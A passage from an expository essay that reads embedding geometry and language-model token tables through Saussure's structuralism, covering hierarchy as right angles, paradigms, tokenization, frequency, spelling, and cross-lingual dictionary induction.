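Nava and Wyart chose the organism tree partly for clarity, so the evidence comes from trees drawn at random from WordNet. They sampled up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees under each of 21 starting words and measured how much the leading patterns in the vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. Vectors of 2,048 numbers calculated from Wikipedia and the output embeddings of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, both matched the prediction substantially better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 starting words, and most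 of these passed a stricter test that shuffled words only within each tree. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. They also filtered out ambiguous words, so the theory doesn't yet cover words such as "bank".

### Hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had explained hierarchy by what a model's vectors should do. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its internal vector and the token's output embedding, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a vector $\ell$ to the internal vector multiplies the ratio of "dog" to "cat" by

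$$e^{\ell\cdot\text{dog}-\ell\cdot\text{cat}}$$

If $\ell$ represents "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat". Its dot products with the vectors for "dog" and "cat" must then be equal, so the difference between those two vectors is at right angles to $\ell$. By the same reasoning, the vector for "mammal" should be the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 and reported that they fit this geometry.

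Nava and Wyart applied the same procedure to vectors built only from their fitted curve. The additions were again close to right angles, with more scatter than in Gemma. A model could therefore acquire this geometry from word counts, without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

A more basic objection is that the right angles may come from the procedure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same right angles for categories made of random words and for untrained output embeddings. Park and colleagues first rescale the embeddings so that they spread equally in all directions. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, this leaves most pairs of embeddings nearly at right angles.

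Suppose that the vectors for "dog", "cat", "owl" and "trout" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let "animal" be the average of all four and "mammal" the average of the first two. The dot product of "animal" with "mammal" is $2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, and the dot product of "animal" with itself is $4\times\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac14$. The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is therefore at right angles to "animal". The same result would hold for four unrelated words with the same arrangement of vectors, such as "dog", "invoice", "Tuesday" and "although".

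The objection doesn't fully refute the finding. Nava and Wyart followed Park and colleagues in estimating each concept from its own random 70 per cent of the words below it, so the words used for a subcategory are no longer all included in those used for its parent category. The angles estimated from shuffled word vectors then depart from 90 degrees, while those estimated from the real vectors stay close to it. Even so, the order of the splits is better evidence that vectors encode a taxonomy, because comparing it with shuffled labels doesn't require estimating a vector for each category.

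### What the relations leave out

These shapes consist entirely of relations between words, which fits the difference claim. But the symmetry that produces them also limits how well those relations can identify individual words. If the entries for pairs of months depended only on the interval between them, renaming every month as the next one, January as February and so on round the year, would leave all the relations among the twelve unchanged. Likewise, swapping "bird" and "fish" in the idealised tree would leave its relations unchanged.

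Comparing the months with the rest of the vocabulary, as Saussure would, helps tell them apart only if that vocabulary is irregular. In the idealised seasonal model, the seasonal words could rotate together with the months, leaving all their relations unchanged. In real text, January can be told from February because of irregularities that break this symmetry, such as the verb "may" or seasonal words that cluster in one part of the year. The most symmetric part of the geometry therefore does the least to identify individual words.

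The closure claim is more defensible as a claim about description than about explanation. A structuralist can derive the circle from the table without mentioning the sun, and can add that the twelve months are a convention that divides a continuous year, much as Saussure thought a language divides thought. WordNet, too, is an arrangement of words made by lexicographers. But the table gets its symmetry from the time of year, the distances between states and the dates of two wars. Whether a vector that reproduces such an order also refers to it is a separate question.

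The link between months and seasons depends on where the writers live. Text by Australians would presumably put "beach" near "January". The seasonal words would then sit half a turn further round the circle, but the months would keep the same relations to one another.

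## Token embeddings and next-word predictions in language models

The vectors that put the months in a circle came from counts of neighbouring words, which ignore word order. A language model reads text in order and predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Almost all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process a text in a stack of layers. Like word2vec, a transformer uses token vectors in two roles, but it has layers between the two.

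### The two tables

A transformer predicts the next token in three steps.

1. It looks up each token of the text in a table of input embeddings, which has one row per token.
2. Its layers combine these rows into a single vector $h$, the *context vector*, which represents the text so far.
3. It takes the dot product of $h$ and each row $u$ of a table of output embeddings, then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

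For a token $a$ in a context $c$, the last step is

$$p(a\mid c)=\frac{e^{h\cdot u_a}}{\sum_v e^{h\cdot u_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Both tables have the same shape, so a model can use one table for both roles. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended sharing, and GPT-2, BERT and Gemma all do it. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues explain in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) why larger models often don't. In the smallest Pythia model, the two tables account for 73 per cent of the 70 million parameters. At 2.8 billion parameters, they account for only 9 per cent, so sharing saves a much smaller share. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have separate tables, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models use one table up to 4 billion parameters and two from 8 billion.

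### Why similar output vectors mean similar uses

To compare two tokens $a$ and $b$ in the same context, we divide one probability by the other. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log p(a\mid c)-\log p(b\mid c)=h\cdot(u_a-u_b)$$

The right-hand side is at most the length of $h$ times the length of $u_a-u_b$. So if two tokens have nearly the same output vector, the model gives them nearly the same probability in any context where $h$ isn't very long.

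Suppose a model can predict only three words, whose output vectors are (3, 1) for "Tuesday", (3, 1.2) for "Wednesday" and (−1, 2) for "vase". The context vector is (2, 0) after "The office is closed on" and (0, 2) after "The potter glazed the".

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office is closed on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| The potter glazed the | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The probabilities of the two days stay within a factor of 1.5 of each other, while "vase" goes from about 3,000 times less likely than "Tuesday" to seven times more likely. Closeness in the output table therefore directly measures substitutability, which is why "hot" and "cold" are close there.

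Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024) prove the converse in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, under the mild condition that the context vectors span the embedding space. If two words are equally probable in every context, then $h\cdot(u_a-u_b)=0$ for every context vector $h$. Under this condition, only the zero vector satisfies the equation, so the two output vectors must be identical.

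In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) work out what the output vectors of a fully trained model look like. They build a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average. They show that the output vectors come from the table's strongest patterns, much as word2vec's vectors come from a table of word pairs. In a small set of sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals such as "dog" and "cat" from "trout" and "eagle". The model also learns stronger patterns earlier in training.

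A table of ones and zeros records which words can fill a place but not how often they do, which is close to Hjelmslev's idea of a paradigm. But this result is for a limiting case, in which each context vector can take any value and has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers per token and a vocabulary of about 50,000. *onóna* (2026), a proposal for models with two shared tables, points out that vectors of $d$ numbers limit the table of log-probabilities to a rank of $d+1$, so each row is a combination of at most $d+1$ basic patterns. Real models therefore can't give every word a pattern of uses independent of all the others.

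### Reading a word and predicting it

Harris's environments include the words on both sides of a gap, but a next-word model scores a token using only the words to its left. Both "a" and "an" can follow "She ate", so their output vectors can be similar. They aren't interchangeable in a finished sentence, because the choice depends on the word that follows. The model should predict "pear" after "a" and "apple" after "an", so their input vectors must differ. *Probability Signature* (2025) supports this distinction between input and output vectors by linking the similarities among input embeddings to the similarities among the distributions of the tokens that follow.

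Bertolotti and Cazzola similarly argue that semantically equivalent words should have similar input vectors, and they offer a theorem for a single-layer network. They call two words semantically equivalent if exchanging one for the other leaves the model's predictions for the rest of the text unchanged. In "the ? of water is half empty", the missing word is probably "glass", and replacing "empty" with "full" doesn't change that.

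The theorem is much weaker than it looks. It bounds the distance between the two vectors by twice the size of a matrix that contains one of them along with the vectors of its context. Under the usual measures of size, any two vectors satisfy this bound, whether or not the words are equivalent, because a matrix is at least as large as any of its rows and the distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The argument from what the model has to predict still makes sense, and Bertolotti and Cazzola report supporting experiments on an artificial language of zeros and ones.

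They use the two notions to state the distributional hypothesis precisely: words have the same effect on their surroundings if and only if they are equally probable in all surroundings. If that were exactly true, the input and output tables would need the same arrangement, so one table could serve as both. "A" and "an" are an exception, but a transformer with a shared table can still handle them because its layers transform the input vectors before scoring. This transformation also avoids a flaw in the one-vector version of word2vec, which could not distinguish words that occur together from words that can replace each other.

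In practice, the two tables are only moderately alike. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. Each figure below is the average cosine similarity between a token's vectors in the two tables.

| Tables compared | As they are | After the best rotation | After the best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and separate output | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
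| Separate output and shared | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Separate input and shared | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

*Representational Capacity* (2026) also found that a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles in several models that store them in separate tables. The two tables still share a good deal of structure, which becomes visible after a rotation.

The shared table resembles the output table more than the input table. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the start of training, when output-side corrections are larger. Scaling up the input-side corrections reduced the bias. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training text, which could account for part of the difference, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern (0.64 against 0.51 after a linear map).

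Gemma uses the same table for input embeddings and next-word predictions, so the scales between opposites that Kozlowski and colleagues found in its input embeddings probably depend heavily on which tokens compete as predictions. Llama 3 has separate tables, which may be part of the reason their results were weaker there.

### Mickus and Sahlgren on the two axes

Mickus starts from the model's output, which is a probability for every word given a context. The context restricts the choice of word but seldom determines it, so a good model spreads its probability over several words. In "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", most of the probability should go to the days of the week. Only one of these words will appear in the sentence, so the relation among them holds *in absentia*. Mickus concludes that language models are models of the paradigmatic axis. The blog post *Take me Down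 to the Paradigm City* describes word vectors as coming from "machines that learn how to fill in word slots".

On this account, words belong to a paradigm by degrees, whereas for Harris a word either belonged to a substitution class or did not. Mickus leaves out models trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT. A distributional model must get its probabilities from a corpus, and feedback training also adjusts them to people's preferences. The thesis therefore applies most clearly to a model before feedback training.

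As for syntagmatic relations, which Sahlgren thought distributional models could also describe, Mickus holds that they only constrain the paradigm.

That seems only half right, because the model contains both paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations. The model's probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. A column lists the words that compete for one position, which is the paradigm Mickus describes. A row shows how probable one word is in each context, which is close to what Harris meant by distribution and shows which words go together. Each entry depends on the dot product of a context vector and an output vector, just as word2vec scores a pair of words with an input vector and an output vector. Comparing two output vectors gives the paradigmatic relation, and comparing an output vector with a context vector gives the syntagmatic one. Someone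 who studies only the output vectors will therefore mostly find paradigmatic relations.

### Paradigms as types

Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021), in *The calculus of language*, want to derive paradigms as explicit classes. They regard the distributional hypothesis as a simplified version of a *structuralist hypothesis*, which holds that what words and sentences convey results from a hidden system of classes and dependencies that linguists can in principle work out from a corpus.

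Gastaldi and Pellissier distinguish three things that a paradigm contributes to a word such as "boy" in "the boy ran home". First, it shows the word's grammatical role, since "girl" or even "sadness" can replace "boy" without making the sentence ungrammatical, but "from" can't. Second, it gives the word the properties that the usual candidates share. A reader who met the unknown word "gavagai" in this position would assume it means something that can run. Third, it determines how much information the choice of word conveys. "Boy" makes up about 0.010 per cent of English text, "girl" 0.013 per cent and "man" 0.063 per cent. They argue that comparing these frequencies is informative because the words compete, whereas comparing "boy" with "down" is not.

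The main difficulty with classifying words by substitution is circularity. In "one girl has gone", "girl" counts as singular because "boy" could replace it and "girls" could not. But that depends on "has" being singular, which we know only because "has" goes with words like "girl". One solution borrows the idea of a *type* from mathematical logic. Given a set of words, one collects every word that can follow all of them, then every word that can come before all of those. If the second step gives back the original set, the set is a type. This definition incorporates the circularity, much as Harris had proposed to identify all elements relative to one another.

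Gastaldi and Pellissier use the example "she must know". They list the most frequent words for each position and allow every combination, such as "they could be". Given "may", "might" and "must", the procedure returns the whole middle list, which includes "could", "should" and "will". Because every combination is allowed, any selection from the middle list would return the same result. The example therefore illustrates the definition but does not show that real text contains such types. Free combination also allows "he did be", which is not standard English. Gastaldi and Pellissier describe the proposal as speculative until they have empirical results.

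The list for the third position mixes eight verbs with "also" and "not". A next-word model has the same problem after "she must", since it also uses only the words to the left. Lists of the words that are common after "she must also" and after "she must not" help separate the two kinds. Seven of the eight verbs appear in these new lists ("get" is missing), and neither adverb does.

Mickus thinks these additions are justified for deriving a grammar, but doubts that distributional models should yield explicit structure at all. Mickus's looser notion fits embeddings better, because the distance between two output vectors can take any value and the table does not mark boundaries between classes.

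### Testing the predicted paradigms

To test whether predicted words form sensible paradigms, Mickus trained two small networks on 20 million sentences, half from Wikipedia and half from BookCorpus, a collection of books. Both predicted a missing word from all the other words in its sentence, but only one had information about word order. Mickus also trained the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word.

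To decide which words count as members of a paradigm, Mickus set a probability threshold for each model so that the word the writer had used would be above it 80 per cent of the time, then kept every word above the threshold. A word passed if it shared at least one part of speech with the writer's word in Wiktionary. The percentages below are for BookCorpus, and the set sizes are averages over the whole test.

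| Model | Most probable word was the writer's | Right part of speech, words above threshold | Right part of speech, ten most probable words | Average number above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With word order | 45% | 87% | 82% | 42 |
| Without word order | 29% | 77% | 72% | 285 |
| word2vec | 3% | 60% | 72% | 26,441 |
| Whole vocabulary, no model | – | 47% | – | – |

Word order clearly helps. A model that ignores it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same context. The Wikipedia results in the third column follow the same pattern, at 84, 72 and 61 per cent. Word2vec's low score there comes largely from the size of its sets, which contain more than a quarter of the vocabulary. Its ten most probable words include as many that fit as the ten most probable words of the network without word order.

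The sets are also larger for open word classes than for closed ones. The network with word order allowed an average of 51 words where the writer had used a verb and 21 where the writer had used an article. English has only three articles, so most of those 21 words must come from other classes, perhaps including "my" and "this".

Part of speech is a fairly easy test, because any noun would pass in the sentence about office hours, including "vase". The experiment shows that the predictions respect grammar, but it doesn't test whether the words in a set are related in meaning. It also can't settle the dispute with Sahlgren, who would expect a model trained on surrounding words to find paradigms too. The networks saw the text on both sides of the gap, so next-word models, which see only the text before it, should produce looser sets.

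### How embeddings change during training

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked embeddings through training in 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, both of which have separate input and output embedding tables. For each version, they used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between words with human similarity ratings and with grammatical classifications.

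The agreement of Pythia's input embeddings with the word similarity ratings in SimLex-999 reached roughly its final level within 10,000 of 142,000 training steps. Their agreement with parts of speech, and with a classification of verbs by the arguments they take, peaked after about 15 per cent of training and then fell slightly. In OLMo, agreement with parts of speech kept rising. Output embeddings gave similar results, so both input and output embeddings acquire semantic and grammatical structure early.

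Pythia's input embeddings reflect similarity ("car" and "truck") far more than relatedness ("car" and "road"). At the end of training, they had a correlation of 0.56 with the similarity ratings in WordSimilarity-353 and 0.21 with the relatedness ratings, while GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. This is good evidence for the two-axes claim, and it fits Mickus's view that language models favour the paradigmatic axis. This difference from GloVe may be due to word order, which GloVe's counts ignore, but Papadimitriou and Prince didn't test this.

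The embeddings continued to change after this structure had settled. The correlation between distances in the input and output tables was low throughout training. It peaked about 15 per cent of the way through, after which the tables diverged. The correlation was higher for frequent words.

Papadimitriou and Prince looked for the pairs of tokens whose distance changed most after step 20,000. The pairs that moved closest together were mainly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits", or "photon" and "photons". The pairs that moved furthest apart typically consisted of a common word and a fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". The researchers suggest that "photon" and "photons" come together because the model is learning what the words mean, and the two forms mean nearly the same thing.

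These pairs belong to Saussure's associative series of words with the same stem, like *enseigner* and *enseignons*. They don't form a paradigm in Hjelmslev's sense, because "photons" can't replace "photon" after "a". A plausible explanation for the pairing is that Papadimitriou and Prince examined input vectors, which represent the words a model reads rather than the words it predicts. The two forms fit different gaps, but they lead readers to expect much the same topics afterwards. Saussure's broad notion may therefore describe the input table better than Hjelmslev's narrower one. One pair in the list, "tumours" and "tumors", is closer to what Harris called free variants.

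Another finding complicates the difference claim. Training starts from random vectors, and the pattern of distances among them partly persisted to the end of training for all but the 100 most frequent words. For nouns, verbs and other content words, the correlation between the initial and final patterns was above 0.1. A word's position relative to the others therefore depends partly on the language and partly on the random starting vectors.

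### Tokens that are not signs

Saussure's units are signs, each of which joins a sound to an idea, but many tokens are not signs. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, mention "somew" and "immedi" among the tokens of current models. Programs called tokenizers produce such fragments, often by *byte-pair encoding*, which does not take meaning into account. The program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in a corpus until the vocabulary is large enough.

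Structuralists recognised units without meanings, such as Saussure's speech sounds and the single letters in Hjelmslev's paradigms. But they identified those units by contrast, as when exchanging *r* for *m* turns *rat* into *mat*. Harris likewise divided "persist" because its pieces recombine in other words. Byte-pair encoding instead joins pieces that often occur together, whether or not they recombine.

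The formula for output embeddings also applies to word fragments. After "somew", nearly all the probability should go to "here" and "hat", which form a two-member paradigm there even though neither has its usual meaning. Distribution still organises the units, but the resulting structure depends on the tokenizer as well as the language. Papadimitriou and Prince avoided this problem by studying only whole words. About 28,000 of the 50,688 tokens in their models are whole words or beginnings of words, and the rest continue a word.

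Gastaldi and Pellissier admit in a footnote that a faithful structuralist method would have to find its units in the same procedure that finds the paradigms, rather than take them as given. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) tries something close to this, with models that learn how to divide text while they learn to predict it. It measures how well the tokens match morphemes in 18 languages. In Tamil and Indonesian, the match rose to a moderate level during training and then declined. In these languages at least, the units that help a model predict text differ somewhat from the units Harris was looking for.

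### The mark of frequency

Two words can fill the same positions and still differ in how common they are. Suppose that $b$ is nine times as probable as $a$ in every context. Then

$$h\cdot(u_b-u_a)=\log 9\approx2.2$$

for every context vector. The output vectors must differ, although the words are perfect substitutes in Hjelmslev's sense. Bertolotti and Cazzola's artificial language contains exactly such a pair, two symbols for zero that mean the same but occur with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The formula also suggests where a model could store frequency, namely along one direction in which all context vectors have about the same coordinate. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found a pattern of this kind, with the logarithm of a token's average probability varying roughly linearly along a common direction.

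Token frequency also affects vector length. Lopardo and colleagues found that the lengths of OLMo's output vectors increase with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decrease for the most common tokens. The input vectors had hardly changed from their initial lengths.

Word frequency also affects how much embeddings change during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) measured how much each token's embedding varied between saved versions of a model. In next-word models, including Pythia, this variation correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of frequency, so common tokens tended to vary less. In two versions of EuroBERT, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Papadimitriou and Prince similarly found that common words reached their final arrangement first. Words of similar frequency rank also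 moved gradually closer together throughout training.

Saussure's account of value has no place for word frequency, because a chess piece has the same value however often players move it. Harris was interested in the frequencies of particular combinations rather than of individual words. Gastaldi and Pellissier treat the choice of a rarer word as more informative, but only among words that compete for the same places. In embeddings, two tokens that don't compete can be close partly because they are about equally common, so a structuralist who reads distances as values would be misled.

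### Spelling from distribution

A language model receives each token as a number in a list, so nothing in that number marks "cat" as closer to "cats" than to "invoice". In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a program to spell tokens from their input embeddings alone. It correctly spelled 32 per cent of unseen tokens for RoBERTa's large version and 33 per cent for GPT-2, but none when given random vectors. Some of the correct spellings came from similar tokens in the training examples, since a program that has seen "dog" can guess "dogs". Removing those similar tokens reduced the scores to about 18 per cent. With GloVe's vectors for whole words, the program spelled only 2 per cent correctly.

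A simpler test, from *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), is to tell whether a token contains a particular letter. Sato and Sasano made this test fairer in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) by comparing tokens of equal length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. GPT-J scored 84.0 per cent and GPT-2 scored 75.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

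To find the source of this information, Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text. In one version, they replaced each token consistently with a random string, so related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming" shared letters only by accident. In another, they replaced every letter at random, so the same word looked different each time.

| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole-word tokens |
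|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token replaced by its own random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The whole-word column shows the part that comes from language. Words that share letters often share a stem or an ending, and so have similar uses. When the replacement breaks that link, the score falls to chance. This doesn't contradict Saussure's view that only convention joins sound to idea, because shared stems and shared suffixes each form one of his associative series.

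The 58.2 per cent score on random letters must come from the tokenizer, since that text contains no language. If the tokenizer joins *b* and *c* early on, it will seldom split a word between them, so a token ending in *b* will seldom precede one beginning with *c*. A model can learn this regularity from the order of the tokens, without access to the letters themselves. To check, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with fixed rules and got 62.4 per cent on random letters. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the traces of the rules, the score fell to 50.1 per cent.

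However, embeddings don't contain a token's full spelling. Hiraoka and Inui found that a classifier could identify a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80 per cent of the time in three of four models, but did progressively worse on later letters. Yet the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 spelled 94 per cent of such tokens correctly when given a few examples. The layers after the embedding supply the rest of the spelling, with a sharp improvement a little before the middle of the network.

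These results extend Saussure's claim about difference further than he might have expected, because relations among tokens carry information even about the form of the signifier. However, the researchers trained the classifiers on tokens whose letters they already knew. The relations group tokens containing an *e* together, but a person has to identify the letter as *e*.

Making a model work out spelling in this way may also be inefficient. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds to each token's embedding a sum of vectors for its first 16 bytes (16 characters in English text). This improved models of 40 million to 800 million parameters on both spelling and standard benchmarks. Itzhak and Levy had found no lasting benefit from teaching spelling in advance, but they used it only to set the embeddings' starting values, which training could then overwrite. The newer method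 keeps the spelling in the input throughout. Its gains indicate that, at least for small models, information about a token's form is useful in addition to its relations to other tokens.

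## Sheep and mouton: comparing the vocabularies of two languages

Saussure's main evidence that value depends on the system comes from comparing languages. If words stood for concepts that existed before language, he argues, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language, but many don't. French *louer* means both what a tenant does with a house and what a landlord does with it, while German has *mieten* for the tenant and *vermieten* for the landlord. Grammar differs too. Sanskrit has a separate form, the dual, for pairs such as eyes and arms, so its plural has a different value from the French plural even though the two usually mean the same thing. *Sheep* and *mouton* also differ in value, because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat.

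This is a good argument against the view that a language is a list of names for ready-made concepts, but a weaker one against the view that people everywhere share many concepts and languages package them differently. On the second view, *louer* combines two shared concepts in one word. Saussure himself uses both concepts, "pay for" and "receive payment for", to explain *louer*, and French readers can tell them apart. His examples show that vocabularies differ, but they don't measure how much.

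### What the argument predicts

We can measure the difference with word vectors. Suppose one program learns vectors from English text and another from French text. The two sets of coordinates are unrelated, but rotation leaves cosines unchanged, so we can look for a rotation that aligns the French vectors with the English ones. If both vocabularies were lists of names for the same concepts, and people wrote about those concepts in the same way, one rotation would put every French word on its English equivalent. If Saussure is right, even the best rotation should leave some French words away from their nearest English equivalents.

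Here are invented PMI values for a few words, with the French neighbours already translated:

| | field | wool | roast | sauce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| mutton | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| mouton | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| shepherd, berger | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stew, ragoût | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

"Sheep" has a cosine of 0.89 with "shepherd" and 0 with "stew", and "mutton" has the reverse. *Mouton* has a cosine of 0.63 with both *berger* and *ragoût*. A rotation that maps *berger* to "shepherd" and *ragoût* to "stew" therefore puts *mouton* halfway between "sheep" and "mutton".

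Two of Saussure's ideas lead to different predictions here. If the difference claim is true, a program should be able to match two vocabularies using only the distances between words within each language. But if each language divides thought in its own way, the two sets of distances should have little in common. A close match would therefore support the difference claim and count against the idea that concepts are peculiar to each language.

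### Building a dictionary from distances

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained vectors for each language separately. They then translated the 5,000 most frequent words with Google Translate and looked for the matrix that brought each word's vector as close as possible to its translation's vector. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by this matrix and took the nearest word in the other language. When the vectors were trained on billions of words of news, the first guess from English to Spanish was right 53 per cent of the time, and one of the first five guesses was right 75 per cent of the time.

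Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning. The program translated *imperio* ("empire") as "dictatorship", "imperialism" or "tyranny", and its first guess for *millas* ("miles") was "kilometers". From English to Vietnamese, the first guess was right only 10 per cent of the time, partly because the Vietnamese vocabulary contained many synonyms and only an exact match with the dictionary counted.

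Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, removed the dictionary. Their method has three steps.

1. One program rotates the English vectors while a second program tries to tell rotated English vectors from French ones. The first program adjusts the rotation until the second can no longer do so reliably.
2. Among frequent words, the program keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour. It treats these pairs as a provisional dictionary and calculates the best rotation for them.
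3. It translates each word by its nearest neighbour, with a correction for words that lie close to a great many others.

They tested 1,500 words per language against 200,000 possible answers, using vectors from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of first guesses that were right.

| English to | Starting from a 5,000-word dictionary | No dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81% | 82% |
| French | 81% | 82% |
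| German | 74% | 74% |
| Russian | 52% | 44% |
| Chinese | 43% | 33% |
| Esperanto | 29% | 28% |

This is strong support for the difference claim. The program's only information about each language is how its words lie relative to one another, and for Spanish this is enough to pair four out of five words correctly. Cowley and colleagues, by contrast, had to supply the pairing themselves when they compared words for water with temperatures. The result is also hard to reconcile with Saussure's picture of thought before language as a nebula, since we would not expect languages that divided a nebula independently to arrive at such similar arrangements.

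### Where the match fails

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) examined the match by linking each of the ten most frequent English nouns to its nearest neighbours and doing the same for the German translations. The two networks had different shapes. In ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, the shapes matched only once. The *mouton* example would lead us to expect such mismatches, but the test is strict, and two sets of English vectors might also fail it.

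They then ran the method of Conneau and colleagues on more languages. For comparison, they gave the program a small starting dictionary of words that both languages spell identically, such as names and loanwords.

| English to | No dictionary | Starting from identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| Polish | 47% | 53% |
| Hungarian | 45% | 47% |
| Turkish | 33% | 39% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43% |
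| Estonian | 0% | 31% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28% |

Finnish and Estonian each have more than ten grammatical cases. Finnish expresses "in the house" with a single word, *talossa*, so the uses of one English noun are spread over many Finnish forms. This resembles Saussure's point about the Sanskrit plural, because the grammar changes what each form contrasts with. Between Estonian and Finnish, which have similar structures, the program got 30 per cent right without a dictionary. Training on 1.7 billion words of Finnish didn't improve the English–Finnish result.

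But the zeros exaggerate the difference between the languages. The same vectors gave about 30 per cent with a crude starting dictionary. When the program was run with different random starting values, it did as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish in roughly one run in ten. The vocabularies did resemble each other, but the search usually failed to find the match. The right-hand column is a better guide to how much they have in common.

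### Similar worlds or similar texts

Mikolov and colleagues explain the resemblance by saying that all common languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. But most of the later tests used Wikipedia in both languages, and encyclopedias cover much the same subjects in much the same way, so the vectors may match because the texts are similar.

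The choice of training texts clearly matters. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish vectors on Wikipedia, proceedings of the European Parliament and medical documents. The method worked well when both languages' vectors came from the same kind of text, but scored close to zero when one language's came from parliamentary debates and the other's from medical documents. Conneau and colleagues scored 45 per cent on English-to-Italian word translation with vectors trained on general web pages and 66 per cent with vectors trained on Wikipedia, and they attribute most of this difference to the corpus.

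They also matched English with English. Two sets of vectors trained on the same corpus from different random starting values matched perfectly, but a set from Wikipedia and a set from newspapers did not, especially for rare words. Since the language and the world are the same, the mismatch must come from what people chose to write about. Some of the mismatch between two languages must also come from differences in subject matter, and two Wikipedias presumably match partly because they cover similar subjects.

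These results don't refute the explanation that the similarities come from a shared world, because people write similar texts partly as a result of living similar lives. Separating the two explanations would require languages whose speakers had little contact and whose texts weren't modeled on the same sources. Few such languages have enough digital text to train good vectors.

### Numbers, dogs and feathers

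A better test of Saussure's argument is to check which words match and whether the mismatches follow a pattern. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They reasoned that if vocabularies label shared concepts, words for common animals, actions and body parts should match well, and any differences should be random. If culture shapes the concepts, even these words should differ, and they should differ less between languages of similar cultures.

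For each word, they took its 100 nearest neighbours and compared its similarity to each with the similarity between their translations in the other language. The neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of these words are much less similar to *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

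| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| Best-matched words (numbers, times, close relatives) | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Two English corpora compared with each other, average word | 0.53 |
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

The second row gives an average ceiling for the other scores, since English compared with itself scores only 0.53 on average. At 0.37, "dog" reaches about 70 per cent of that ceiling, and "feather" reaches less than a quarter. These percentages are rough because the ceiling for a particular word may be higher or lower than the average. The scores correlate only moderately (0.33) with human ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other.

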